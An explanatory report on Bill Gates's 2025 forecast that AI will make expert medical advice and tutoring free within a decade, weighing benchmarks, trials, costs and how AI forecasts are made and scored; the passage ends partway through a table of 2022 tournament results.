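# How well forecasts of AI reaching expert-level advice and falling costs have held up

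## What was predicted, and what would count as its coming true?

On 4 February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted on *The Tonight Show* that artificial intelligence (AI) would make expert advice free within a decade. He told the host, Jimmy Fallon, that intelligence is rare today, but that with AI, "over the next decade, that will become free, commonplace", and by "that" he meant "great medical advice, great tutoring", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*. The date comes from a photo caption in Complex's *Bill Gates Jokes About LSD Experimentation* (2025) and puts the deadline in February 2035. By early December 2026 only 22 of the 120 months had passed, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast came true, only how far each part of it has got.

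The forecast is based on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that run today's chatbots. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to answer questions and carry on conversations. The same model can explain a blood test, correct an essay or draft a contract, so one forecast could cover both doctors and tutors.

### The remark and the headlines

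Gates did not say, in the sentence with the ten-year deadline, that AI will replace doctors and teachers, although most people who have heard of the forecast know it that way. The headline came from CNBC's story of 26 March 2025, seven weeks after the show. The copy on a Dallas station's site, NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*, says AI will replace "many doctors and teachers" within ten years, but none of the remarks it quotes from Gates goes that far. An Australian reprint, Huddleston's *Bill Gates*, drops the "many". Two days after CNBC's story, eWeek's *Bill Gates Predicts AI Will Replace Many Doctors, Teachers Within 10 Years* (2025) said jobs in medicine and education would become obsolete. *AI will end scarcity of medical expertise, Bill Gates says*, from the trade magazine Becker's Hospital Review, stayed closest to the transcript, in which Gates told Fallon that AI would solve the shortage of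 doctors and mental health professionals.

CNBC's headline combined two things Gates said. His ten-year forecast was about advice and tutoring. Tech.co's *Bill Gates* (2025) reports that he also answered "Not for most things" when Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, and wondered aloud about a working week of two or three days. In that account, Fallon was asking about the future in general rather than the next ten years.

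The deadline has also shifted. In September 2026, Infobae's *Bill Gates proyecta un futuro con IA accesible para todos* (2026) presented the 2025 appearances as recent, with a reworded quotation in which AI will be able to do most human tasks within ten years. A reader counting from that article would put the deadline in 2036.

Gates was more careful elsewhere. In his 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, he gave AI five to ten years to revolutionize teaching and learning (so 2028 to 2033, earlier than the television deadline) and wrote that it would never replace what students and teachers do together in the classroom. Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025) reported that he told a Harvard audience, the day before the Fallon interview, that machines would "eventually" and "probably" be better than humans at diagnosis, but he gave no year. In a June 2025 Microsoft Research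 podcast, its president, Peter Lee, asked whether AI would replace doctors and what the world would look like in five years. Gates answered that "yes, we'll have doctors", with nearly free intelligence working alongside them. In his January 2026 letter, which Fortune published as Pringle's *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (2026), he wrote of always-available, high-quality medical advice that "We aren't quite there yet", because developers still had to make the systems more reliable and connect them to doctors and nurses who could check and overrule them.

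### Four claims in one sentence

The television forecast packs together at least four claims, and any of them could come true without the others.

The easiest claim to check is that AI matches experts on tests. Researchers check it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. A typical medical question describes a 60-year-old with chest pain and lists five possible diagnoses, one of which is right. A test of this kind won Gates over. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to build a model that could pass Advanced Placement biology, a college-level exam for American high-school students. He expected this to take two or three years. By his account, within months the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and an outside expert gave it the top grade. To confirm the claim for medicine, an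 AI system would have to score at least as well as practicing doctors on new questions that could not have been in its training text. If its scores fell well below the doctors' on such questions, that would count against the claim. Even a clear win would be limited evidence. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who joined Gates on the Microsoft Research podcast, called the US medical licensing exam a great test for human beings but not for an AI, because its questions are not the right ones to show whether a system is ready to diagnose.

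The claim that people who use AI get better results is about the outcome in use, meaning what happens to patients, students or clients, rather than how the system scores on tests. That outcome also depends on what the user does. A parent whose child has a fever has to work out which details matter, type them in, make sense of the reply and decide whether to drive to the hospital. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance. For example, one group of parents might get a chatbot while the other searches the web as usual. If parents chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot may be younger or better educated, and that alone could explain a difference. The trial would support the claim if the chatbot group made the right decision more often, and would count against it if that group did equally well or worse.

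A study that Bubeck described on the podcast shows how much these two claims can differ. By his rough figures, doctors working alone got about 75% of a set of written cases right, ChatGPT alone got about 90%, and doctors with ChatGPT's help got about 80%. Most of ChatGPT's advantage disappeared when a person had to use it, and Bubeck's explanation was that how a system presents its answers matters at least as much as its intelligence. The participants were doctors with written cases, not patients with symptoms, so the figures don't show what would happen to the parent at two in the morning. They do show that a system's test score alone isn't enough to predict how well people will do with its help.

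The forecast about money combines two different things. One is running cost, which is what it costs to have an AI model do a given piece of work, mostly in chips and electricity. When Gates told AARP, the American association for older people, that intelligence "almost becomes free", he gave an example much like a patient uploading an MRI report and asking what it means. The claim holds if the cost of an equally good explanation of the report keeps falling until it is negligible, and several forecasters have estimated how fast it will fall each year. The claim fails if the cost levels off, or if only weak models get cheap while reliable advice still needs expensive ones.

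Service price is what a buyer pays for expert help, such as the fee for a doctor's visit or a tutor's hourly rate. It may not fall when AI models become cheaper to run. An algebra tutor may cut her rate because a free app now explains quadratic equations, or she may keep her rate and spend the hour on motivation and exam nerves. A large and lasting drop in what families and patients pay, after adjusting for general inflation, would confirm the claim. Flat or rising prices would refute it, however cheap the models had become.

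### Why both sides could claim victory

The wording of Gates's prediction doesn't settle whether it would have come true if, in February 2035, a free chatbot outscored specialists on every medical exam and half of all adults took their health questions to it, but a visit to the doctor cost more than it did in 2025. His defenders would say he was right, and his critics would disagree.

"Great" does not specify a measure or a comparison. Defenders would point to exam scores, and critics to patients who followed the advice and got no better. The judgment also depends on whether the advice is compared with that of the best doctor in the city, an average doctor, or no doctor at all. Gates often has the last comparison in mind. On the podcast, he said that for people in Africa who never meet a doctor, the comparison is with nothing. Advice could easily be better than nothing and still be worse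 than what a patient in Boston gets today.

Gates's use of "free" is ambiguous, partly because of his own analogy. He told Fallon that computing used to be expensive and "basically became free". That is a fair description of the running cost of a calculation, but people still pay for laptops and phones. If "free" medical advice means the same thing, an answer would cost almost nothing to produce, and patients could still pay for doctor's visits without proving him wrong. Viewers probably took him to mean something closer to an end to doctor's bills.

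"Commonplace" might mean that anyone can get the advice, that most people do get it, or that most people get it and act on it. The word "replace" comes from the headlines, but it is now central to the public argument. An AI system can take over a task such as reading a scan or marking an essay while the number of doctors and teachers stays the same, and laws could keep that number from falling. In his August 2026 essay, Gates proposed reserving some work for people even where machines can do it. He wrote that a robot could tell a patient about an incurable disease, but added, "Yet it shouldn't", a line quoted in Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs*. In the interview reported in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he suggested a looser approach for health care and education, in which society might protect the profession while its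 members use AI to do better work. If governments follow that advice, the number of working doctors in 2035 will be a very poor measure of what AI can do.

*AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026) also warned that the tool that lets people learn more than ever could lead many of them to learn less, a risk the television forecast left out. Tutoring could then be free and common while students' results got worse.

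### Earlier forecasts of the same kind

Gates's forecast follows many similar ones. According to *Digital Futures Past* (2019), a history of data in medicine, the hematologist B.J. Davis claimed at an IBM medical symposium in 1959 that computers could diagnose disease from raw data instead of textbooks. In 1970 the physician William Schwartz forecast in *Medicine and the Computer* that computers would augment the intellectual work of physicians and in some cases largely replace it. Expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, reached expert level on some narrow tasks in the 1970s, but few if any were actively advising physicians by 1987, when *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987) set out to explain why the promised revolution had not occurred. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then sold it to hospitals as an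 adviser on cancer treatment, and in 2022 agreed to sell the data and analytics side of its health business to an investment firm. Similar forecasts include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's in 2016 about radiologists and the online educator Sal Khan's in 2023 about AI tutors.

The expert systems and Watson both performed impressively in tests, but this did not lead to similar success in the clinic. That is a good reason to score test results and outcomes in use separately this time.

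### The forecast as questions that someone could settle

People who run forecasting contests avoid arguments over wording by fixing the resolution in advance, that is, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. A question that can resolve cleanly needs a date, a measure and a threshold. Gates supplied only the date. Here is one way to fill in the rest:

1. By 4 February 2035, will two randomized trials, each with at least 1,000 patients, find that people who consult a free AI system choose the right level of care (home, doctor or emergency department) at least as often as people who consult a family doctor, give or take two percentage points?
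2. By the same date, will two randomized trials, each lasting a full school year, find that students with a free AI tutor finish no more than 0.05 standard deviations behind students with a human tutor on a mathematics test?
3. Will the US government's price index for physicians' services, after general inflation, stand at least 25% lower in January 2035 than in February 2025?

The standard deviation (SD) in the second question measures how widely scores spread, and researchers use it to compare learning gains across different tests. A gap of 0.05 SD is small. It would put an average student with the AI tutor at about the 48th percentile of students with human tutors.

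Each threshold is a judgment, and others could be reasonable. A family doctor is a lower standard than Gates's "great doctor", and a 25% fall in price is far from free. Requiring two trials guards against a single lucky result, since researchers may have run dozens by 2035. None of the questions tests whether such systems are "commonplace", which would need a survey of how many people use them.

The third question is the one Gates's defenders would dispute. They could say that he promised free advice, not cheaper doctors, and they could also fairly object to the measure. The index tracks what doctors charge, so a patient who asks a chatbot instead of going to the doctor saves the whole fee without changing the index. A survey of what households paid to get their last medical question answered would capture that saving. But it would also count bad free advice as a saving, so it would be of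 little use without the trials in the first question.

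## How are forecasts of AI progress made?

Gates gave a date but no method. Other forecasters are more open about their methods, which include extending trend lines, surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments and reading prices from prediction markets. Many of the forecasts that reach the public, however, are like his, the judgment of one well-known person. Most forecasting work produces capability forecasts, which predict what an AI system will be able to do and by when. Much less of it covers what patients, students and clients will receive or what they will pay.

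### Extending a trend line

A trend forecast fits a curve to past measurements and extends it to find the date when it crosses a chosen level. One widely used series of measurements comes from METR, an organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own. METR gives each system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. A system's 80% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR expects the system to succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. A system with a three-hour horizon usually finishes a three-hour task much faster than a person would.

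Suppose someone wants to know when the 80% horizon will reach eight hours, roughly a working day. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is:

doubling time × log₂(8 ÷ current horizon in hours)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. In mid-April 2026 the best published horizon was about 1.5 hours, which left 2.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. (These are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for both horizons.) At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach eight hours after 316 days, in late February 2027.

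On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Only 1.4 doublings remained, and every date moved forward:

| Doubling time | Starting from 1.5 hours on 15 April 2026 | Starting from 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | August 2027 | End of January 2027 |
| 131 days | Late February 2027 | Early November 2026 |
| 89 days | Mid-November 2026 | Early September 2026 |

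The starting point is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's 95% confidence interval for the 3.1-hour figure as 1.6 to 6.7 hours. If the figure doubles every 131 days, it would reach eight hours in March 2027 starting from the bottom of that range, or in June 2026 starting from the top.

The choice of curve matters just as much. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, so the best horizon grew by 2.3 hours in the five months to April 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches eight hours around March 2027, while an exponential curve reaches it in August 2026. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line did. It decided against an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the early data would produce very different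 ceilings. That is sensible, but it doesn't rule out a later slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing.

Trend forecasts can also underestimate progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated that the older trend implied a 50% horizon of just under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and raised its guess to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach 24.

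Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR revised its set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When Metavert checked METR's data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from May, so the September date in the table had passed with no new measurement to test it. Even a perfect forecast of this series would cover only self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria, which are very different from advising a worried parent who describes a child's fever.

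### Surveys, tournaments and markets

A survey collects the judgments of people who know the field and usually reports the median answer, which has half of the respondents on either side. Surveys can cover things that have no trend line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists their weaknesses as framing (the wording shapes the answer), selection (the people who reply differ from those who don't) and anchoring (respondents stay close to whatever number they have just seen). In surveys of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The new median was 24 years away, and forecasters have long tended to put such AI 15 to 25 years away. The review leaves open whether the change reflects that tendency or what researchers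 learned from rapid progress.

Some organizers use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of outspoken or senior people, but it doesn't show whether the group forecasts accurately.

Tournaments address that problem. Organizers write many questions with fixed rules for resolution, collect probabilities and score everyone once the answers are known. They can then give more weight to forecasters with good records. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The method works best on questions that resolve soon. As Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) point out, some questions take many years to resolve, and organizers may not be able to pose the hundred or more short-term questions that reliable scores require. Someone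 with an excellent record of predicting elections a year ahead may have no special skill at predicting medical care in 2035.

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who know better can profit by correcting the price, so it can reflect news within minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described such markets in 2026 as a multi-billion-dollar industry in which AI forecasters had begun to trade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people try to exploit the wording of the resolution rules. Few traders also have much reason to correct a wrong price on a distant event unless the exchange pays interest. A trader who is certain that an event will happen by 2035 and pays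 90 cents for the contract earns about 11% over eight years, less than an ordinary savings account might pay.

### Statements by prominent individuals

Readers mostly cannot see what an individual's forecast is based on. The head of an AI company may have seen models that nobody outside the company has, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they may also be raising money or recruiting staff, and predicting a striking date helps with both.

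*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of a large expert panel, collects several forecasts of AI progress. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That deadline has passed, but Musk named no test that could settle whether he was right. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that something one could "sort of reasonably call" artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five to ten years away, possibly closer to five. By AGI he meant AI with all of people's cognitive abilities. His range conveys uncertainty better than a single year would, but "sort of reasonably" leaves a lot of room to dispute whether a given system counts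 as AGI.

A financial stake doesn't fully explain why these leaders expect such fast progress. The same panel found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its industry members and those of its computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. However, only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at one of the five leading AI companies it lists, and the comparison doesn't show what those companies' leaders would forecast if someone paid them for accuracy.

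### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

That panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), combines a survey with parts of a tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. The organizers provide the rules for resolving questions in advance and tie part of the pay to accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

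The experts who chose to take part were not typical of those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight than others to correct for such gaps, and the results barely changed, although weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

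In the forecast closest to everyday professional work, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The median member of the public predicted 10%. The experts also each gave a cautious figure, which they thought the share had a 75% chance of reaching or exceeding. The median of these figures was 9%.

Panelists in that forecast saw a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose researchers later revised their estimate to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who answered 18% was predicting a ninefold rise from the original baseline, but a little over fourfold from the revised midpoint. Nobody knows what the panel would have answered had it seen 4.1%. The measure also covers use of AI rather than results, so a lawyer who spends an hour fixing a chatbot's bad draft may well count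 as having had AI's help.

In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI and defined it with unusual care. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine out of ten colleagues, by 2025 standards) in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
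- Its running cost is no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

The second condition excludes a system that only a government could afford to run, but it allows systems that cost more than a human expert. If an hour of a tax lawyer's work costs $200, a system that needs $1,000 of computing to do the same work would qualify, so AGI in this sense could arrive without making expert advice any cheaper.

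The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For an expert who gave exactly the median answers, the overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The same expert put the chance of arrival by 2065 at 75% if AGI arrives at all, which makes 60% overall. The overall chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date of 2050.

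The panel also expected slower progress than the trend lines. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, while every date in the table above falls in 2026 or 2027. Starting from 1.5 hours, the experts' forecast implies a doubling time of at least 18 months, compared with about six and a half months on METR's slowest trend. The experts evidently expected progress to slow sharply or didn't trust the trend.

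### What did "23%" mean?

One of LEAP's first questions described three versions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each version at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the "rapid" version.

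The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One gave the example of an election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. The institute then changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world looks most like the rapid version.

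The share of the panel an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from her own probability of rapid progress. For example, she might think rapid progress has only a 10% chance, but expect 95% of the panel to recognize it if it comes and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her expected share is then 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%. A colleague who trusts the panel to be unanimous and correct would give the same answer if he thought the chance was 23%. Both answers affect the published average in the same way, so readers can't tell the two beliefs apart. Some panelists may also have skipped the arithmetic and written down their own probability.

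The odd wording lets the institute score the answers and reward accuracy. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments, which makes sense for questions that may never have an agreed answer. But the question the institute could score was no longer the one readers cared about. Asking panelists for both their own probability and the expected vote would have avoided most of this problem.

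### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome, such as economic growth in 2050, assuming a given level of AI progress. When economists all assume the same AI, differences between their forecasts reflect disagreement about its effects rather than about how capable it will be. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put such questions to 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average.

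Participants first forecast the US economy with no assumption about AI, then again for three levels of AI capability in 2030. At the "slow" level, AI could do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. At the "moderate" level, it could do almost all freelance software jobs that would take that person up to five days. At the "rapid" level, it surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants were also warned that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

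On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. Yet with no assumption about AI, their median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5% for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. Under the rapid scenario, their median was 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. The AI professionals' median for the late 2040s under the same scenario was 5.3%. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecast under the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than their forecast with no assumption about AI.

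The economists also expected rapid AI progress to shrink the workforce. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% with no assumption about AI and 55% under the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline in the rapid scenario, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an aging population and other trends.

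The economists most often said such capable AI would add so little to growth because adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity and personal computers. That helps explain why the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. This matters for judging Gates's forecast because even people who agreed on every capability forecast could still disagree about what happens to wages and prices.

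The gap between the scenarios does not isolate AI's effect. A world with rapid AI progress may also have more investment, cheaper energy and fewer wars, so its economy might grow faster even if AI contributed nothing. Karger and colleagues give a similar caveat about their jobs estimate.

### The questions panels rarely ask

Few of these forecasts cover expert services. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030. The economists put health professionals near the top, and this did not clearly change under the rapid scenario. These answers bear on whether AI will replace doctors, but not on what a visit will cost or whether patients will get better advice.

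The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys cover a wide range of topics. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers topics including company valuations, hiring and data centers, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The survey of June and July 2026, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, came closer to medicine. Its median expert predicted that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. New drugs could produce that gain even if chatbots gave poor advice.

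Experts in the same survey estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. These are forecasts of how much people will value AI. The survey had no question about fees, which could stay the same even if that value rises. For example, a patient could value a free chatbot at $1,500 a month and still face the same doctor's bill.

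None of the questions highlighted in these reports is about what a doctor's visit, an hour of tutoring or a lawyer's work will cost. Murphy and colleagues did ask how much AI would be used during school hours, which is close to tutoring, but they dropped the question from their analysis because so many respondents had misread it.

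## How are forecasts scored, and how did the scored ones do?

Enough forecasting questions about AI have been settled since 2016 for researchers to check how accurate the forecasters were. Almost all of these questions concern test scores, company revenue and similar figures. The results give some idea of how far to trust a panel's numerical forecasts of AI progress, but they can't show whether Gates was right about doctors and tutors.

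### Two ways to score one forecast

Once a question has resolved, a formula turns each forecaster's probability into a score.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants predicted, among other things, what year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

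The Brier score for a single question is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The experts' score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. One common version, in which lower is again better, is

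−log₂(probability given to what happened)

For the experts this is −log₂(0.086) = 3.54. The table gives both scores for the Olympiad question, and the scores the same forecasts would have earned if AI had fallen short.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if AI had fallen short | Log score if AI had fallen short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 3.54 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
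| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 5.44 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| A 50% guess | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Both groups scored much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. The superforecasters did worse than the experts, with a Brier score 14% higher and a log score 54% higher. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a log score grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so anyone who had called AI gold impossible would have scored infinity. The log score therefore suits cases where the difference between "unlikely" and "practically impossible" matters a great deal.

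Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating to look bold or hedging to look safe makes her expected score worse.

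The Olympiad result alone is weak evidence against either group, because a single surprise can't show whether a forecaster was bad or unlucky. A fair judgment needs many questions. An event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 times. If the superforecasters had also given 2.3% to three other events, none of which happened, their total Brier score over the four questions would be 0.96, slightly better than the 1.00 for someone who said 50% every time. Under the log score, they would need five such additional events to do better.

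### Calibration and the forecasts to beat

With many questions, researchers can also check calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), which tested AI systems as forecasters, lists calibration as one of two requirements for a good Brier score, along with giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

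A score also means little without a baseline to compare it with, because forecasters who can't beat a simple calculation have added nothing to it. Two baselines are common. The "no change" baseline predicts that the last known value will stay the same, and the trend baseline predicts that it will keep changing as it has been. If an industry has revenue of $4.7 billion that has been tripling each year, the first predicts $4.7 billion for the following year and the second predicts $14.1 billion.

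### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

The oldest of the scored exercises is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. They asked 352 machine-learning researchers how many years it would take before each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers six and a half years later. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers' answers implied about nine. The median answers had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and picking probabilities at random about 0.33.

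Levermore also tested whether the researchers had the pace right. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner.

The 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.215 a forecaster would have scored by giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that had happened (10 of 32). Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, and the researchers deserve credit for coming close to it. But their opinions about which tasks would come first improved the score very little. Those opinions did carry some information, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones. He also rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey, which made the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

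About 70% of the total penalty came from six milestones that the scorer treated as forecasts of a 10% chance and judged AI to have achieved. These were writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining moves in a computer game, and generating new video of a scene. Most of these are things a chatbot does, and answering questions is close to giving advice. The 2016 forecasts were therefore too cautious about the kind of work doctors and tutors do, although AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in game playing and robotics.

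The count of ten is partly a matter of opinion, and Levermore put the plausible range at 7 to 15. Alexander graded the same list in mid-2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and disagreed with him on only one milestone, writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Alexander judged that AI had done this in 2023, the researchers' median date, and counted the forecast as exactly right. But Levermore's rounding gave the essay only a 10% chance, so counting it as achieved would have worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, close to the 0.25 earned by giving every milestone a 50% chance.

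Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, met five more milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

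Alexander suspects that the two groups got different results despite similar expertise because people partly answer with a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "hard, but not impossible, so about six years". Someone who reasons this way would predict 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the reasoning was the same. The survey data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if everyone answered this way. If Alexander is right, some of the first survey's accuracy was luck.

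### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and build a public record, and offered prize money for accuracy. The time until resolution ranged from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023.

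Across all the questions together, he found no sign that the site's combined forecast was too fast or too slow. By category, the results differed:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but by little enough that chance could explain it.

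Accuracy was poor overall. Metaculus scores forecasts of quantities on a log scale, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly across the whole allowed range scores zero. The AI questions averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of the AI forecasts scored below zero. The AI questions may have been harder. When forecasters were too optimistic, they usually missed by a lot. The true value was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the range they had predicted than in the next four-tenths.

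Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts on questions that attracted more forecasters did no better than the rest. A ten-year forecast like Gates's looks much further ahead than any in this comparison.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on topics such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out four AI results, one from the Olympiad and three from benchmarks. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY has reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

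| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
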